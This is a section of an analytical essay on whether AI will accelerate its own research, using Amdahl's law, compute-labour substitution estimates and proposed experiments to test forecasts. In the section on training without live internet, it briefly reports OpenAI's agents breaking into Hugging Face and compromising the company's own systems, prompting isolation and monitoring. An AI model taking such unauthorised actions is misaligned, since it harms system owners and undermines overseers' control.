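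### How one slow stage limits the whole

Suppose a research idea takes 20 working days, of which a researcher spends ten writing code and four studying the results, and the training runs take six. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the idea takes 11 days, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the idea would still take ten days. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *k*, then

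overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

A researcher can start on other ideas during the six days it takes the runs to finish, but testing those ideas also requires chips. If the laboratory's chips are already busy, more ideas will only make the queue longer, unless the experiments become smaller or researchers choose them better.

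The law helps interpret the very large gains that staff report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers such polls very weak evidence. If staff really are 12 times as productive and the company as a whole progresses twice as fast, then *p* is about 0.55. The other 45 per cent of the process hasn't sped up, so even infinitely fast work on the rest would make the company only 2.2 times as fast. But AI may instead have made every stage about twice as fast, in which case no such ceiling is near.

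Both possibilities produce the same doubled pace today but lead to very different forecasts. Companies could distinguish them by publishing how long each stage of a typical project takes and how this changes over time. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and thinks compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

Counts of code need similar care. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) nevertheless argued in a July note that, if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that each researcher's output has more than doubled. In one such model, where coding used to take half of a researcher's time,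 writing eight times as much code with nothing else changed multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The company as a whole gains less, because research also needs chips. If labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, a 2.8-fold gain in labour raises research effort 1.7-fold. This matches the effect of AI implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic, but the calculation relies on so many assumptions that the agreement may be luck.

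People can also work faster without producing much more of value. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people are tempted to use AI for extra tasks that they would not otherwise have considered worth the time.

### Randomising compute budgets

Estimates of how well labour can replace compute have so far relied on company accounts, which don't contain the necessary figures. A laboratory could measure how well it does so directly by randomly assigning different amounts of compute and numbers of AI agents to similar teams with the same goal, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given level. One group would have the usual number of chips for experiments and the usual number of agents. Another would have a tenth as many chips for experiments and ten times as many agents. The chips that run the agents would be counted separately.

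If labour and compute have equal weight in the production function, the two groups should progress equally fast at an elasticity of 1. The group with fewer chips should progress at 60 per cent of the other group's pace at an elasticity of 0.83, 39 per cent at 0.71, and 20 per cent at 0.5. An experiment with a few dozen teams could detect these differences if results don't vary too much between teams. A third group, with a tenth of the chips and no extra agents, would show how much weight compute has.

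Researchers' own guesses about that weight disagree badly. In the interviews behind *AI 2027*, they thought that losing nine tenths of their compute would slow them down by 40 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, this gives compute a weight α of about 0.22, since 0.1^0.22 is 0.6. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount. If those losses do equal harm, then

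0.7^α = 0.6^(1−α)

and α is about 0.59. The same answers imply that the agents raise a team's research effort by only about 23 per cent, because either loss would reduce it to 81 per cent of its usual level. These were hypothetical questions, and few people can judge such trades accurately. But the guesses put the weight of compute at anything from a fifth to three fifths, which is a good reason to run the experiment.

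This experiment would have two weaknesses. An idea that works on small models may fail on large ones, so the laboratory would have to test the best ideas from each group at full scale. Teams with few chips might also need months to learn how to work well with so many agents, so a short trial would exaggerate the bottleneck. A greater obstacle than either is that a company competing with others would be reluctant to take chips away from good researchers.

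Companies sometimes restrict their own research for other reasons. In August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems because the model might have dangerous hacking skills. The following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. Because researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, the episode is weak evidence of how they would cope with fewer. It suggests that limits on a single model won't produce the scarcity that such a test requires.

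### If the supply of chips stops growing

A worldwide shortage of chips or money would provide a larger test. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms account for 0.3 of the 0.55 units of ability that the best models gain each year. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would fall to about 55 per cent of its recent pace. AI would have to speed up algorithmic research 1.8-fold to restore the earlier pace.

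People who believe in a compute bottleneck would expect a bigger fall, because algorithmic research would also slow once the number of experiments stopped growing. Davidson would expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment, at least for a while. A year or two of flat compute should be enough to tell a collapse in algorithmic progress from an acceleration, but smaller changes would be undetectable because it's uncertain how much algorithms contribute now.

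A stall could mislead observers because it would probably come with a fall in investment, and a laboratory that was losing staff might slow down for that reason alone. A company could also move chips from serving customers to research, so that its experiments kept growing when its total compute did not. The test therefore requires figures for research compute, which is one reason Anthropic's proposal to publish how laboratories allocate their compute matters.

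### Laboratories that have fewer chips

Some laboratories already work with much less compute than the leaders, including most of those that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Patel estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. At first sight, this short lag is strong evidence that chips matter little.

By a rough calculation, the lag is suspiciously short. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year and training compute a little over threefold, their product grows about 20-fold a year. A laboratory with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the leader's training compute should then be about nine months behind. A four-month lag implies that the leader uses only 2.7 times as much compute. Either the training runs are closer in size than the companies' total resources suggest, or the followers are getting help.

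Distillation is one likely source of help, because it lets a follower benefit from the leader's experiments and data without paying for them. A leading company that had run out of new chips would have no better model to distill.

A cleaner comparison would use only laboratories that let an auditor confirm that their training data contained no outputs of stronger models. If these laboratories lagged by nine months or more, distillation would explain much of why the measured lag is only four months. If they still lagged by four, the shortage of chips would look much less serious. A similar test may arise without an auditor, because rivals can't query the unreleased models that Anthropic now uses internally.

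It would be even more informative if a laboratory with few chips repeatedly made important advances first, because it wouldn't know beforehand, as followers do, that the goal was achievable. McCandlish's worry that details of Anthropic's speed-up would help its rivals suggests that he thinks they could copy much of it with the chips they have. But they might not have been able to discover it with those chips.

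### Trying new learning algorithms on unfamiliar jobs

A different experiment would test the isolation argument. Davidson expects a learning algorithm that AI researchers develop on digital tasks to work for real jobs as well, while Reed expects each kind of work to require its own records and practice. Researchers could develop an algorithm using only code, mathematics and computer games, then make no further changes to it. Other people would pick occupations at random and record the work. The AI and human trainees would learn from comparable amounts of practice, and experienced workers would grade the results without knowing whose they were.

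The useful number is the ratio of the practice the AI needs to the practice a person needs. If trainees reach an acceptable standard after 200 hours and the AI after 400, the ratio is 2. At a ratio of 1,000, the AI would need 200,000 hours, about a third of what Davidson's four months of recordings would supply. Reed would predict a low ratio for jobs that resemble programming and a very high one for most others, and would expect the AI never to learn some jobs.

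The sample of jobs should include work that people rarely write about, because a model that has read a hundred textbooks on accountancy has an advantage in that field. Comparing the first algorithm with a second, whose developers could use records of real work from the beginning, would show how much isolation had reduced the first one's performance. If the second did no better on jobs that were new to both, Reed's argument would be much weaker.

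Researchers could start tracking the ratio now with existing models. Kokotajlo expects AI's inefficiency at learning to disappear fairly soon after AI takes over AI research. If the ratio is still in the thousands a year or two after AI takes over that research, he and Davidson will have been wrong about the step their reply to the isolation argument depends on. A high ratio before then wouldn't count against them.

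### Training without the live internet

OpenAI is already running something like a large trial of isolation for safety reasons. In July its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and compromised some of the company's own research systems. By September it was isolating its riskiest workloads from the internet, according to *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said all its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

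If capabilities keep rising at the same rate, it will be hard to maintain that a model needs a live connection to the world while it trains. But these models are isolated only in that they have no new contact with the world during training. They still learn from an enormous stock of past human writing. People design the tasks and verifiers, decide what to train next, and can add new data whenever they like. The public uses the finished products, and OpenAI learns from their failures what to fix. The arrangement therefore can't show what a system would learn without human data, or how long a laboratory could keep improving its models if nobody supplied anything new.

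It also has little bearing on Reed's argument, because the records he thinks AI lacks, of how people negotiate a deal or run a factory, mostly aren't on the live internet either. A slowdown would be just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI introduced other safeguards at the same time. Monitoring alone can use about 20 per cent as much compute as running the monitored models, and teams lost time rebuilding their work in more restricted systems. Comparing two training runs that differ only in web access would be fairer, but after July few people would want OpenAI to try it.

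### Test scores and results in use

Reed predicts that test scores will climb while ability outside the laboratory barely changes. Naam has made the most detailed attempt to measure the difference. He compares the length of task that models should complete 80 per cent of the time, judging by their benchmark scores, with the length they actually complete at that rate inside AI companies. The actual length is about nine minutes in Google DeepMind's data. In OpenAI's data it is about 16 minutes, after he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

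Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The 80 per cent success threshold also favours Naam's case. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the length of task they complete half the time is closer to hours than to minutes.

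For a forecast, the trend in the gap matters more than its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the benchmark figure doubles every four months and the gap stays constant, real work lags the benchmark by about 20 months. That would delay a near singularity without ruling it out. If the gap keeps growing, the lag isn't fixed, and benchmark trends can't show when research will be automated. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October, because the 80 per cent figure at OpenAI rose much more slowly than the forecasts. That is only four months of data from one company, and researchers may have been giving their agents harder tasks as the models improved.

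Companies could correct for this by testing each new model on the same sample of real requests. They could also measure how much human work an agent's output needs before anyone can use it. In March, METR did a similar check by asking whether the real projects would accept code that had passed SWE-Bench. If the share of output that people accept rises along with test scores, the tests are a reasonable guide, but if only the scores rise, Reed's Goodhart Singularity has begun, at least in software. Fields with weaker checks than software need this measurement more, and hardly anyone is making it.

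Each of these tests concerns how soon a singularity might come or how fast it would unfold, so no single result would prove one impossible.

| Observation | What it would favour | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies' pace keeps rising through 2027, mostly because of AI | A near singularity | Compute and spending are also rising |
| The pace levels off at about twice the old rate | Fast, steady progress without an explosion | A new training method could restart the acceleration |
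| Teams with a tenth of the chips and ten times the agents keep up with ordinary teams | An explosion on fixed chips | Their ideas may fail on large models |
| Those teams fall far behind | A compute bottleneck, so slower progress | They may need longer to reorganise |
| Algorithms improve faster during two years of flat research compute | A near singularity, even if chips run short | Laboratories may still be using up older ideas |
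| Laboratories with few chips make major advances first, without distillation | A weak compute bottleneck | They may build on published ideas that others paid to test |
| An algorithm developed on digital tasks learns unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as people do | Davidson's view that lack of outside data causes only a short delay | The chosen jobs may be unusually well documented |
| AI takes over AI research but still needs thousands of times more practice than people | Reed's view that broad superintelligence will come late | A better algorithm could still turn up |
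| OpenAI's models improve as fast without live internet access | The view that training needs no live connection | People still supply data, tasks and direction |
| Test scores rise much faster than success on a fixed set of real tasks | A later date than benchmarks suggest | Reliability may improve suddenly |
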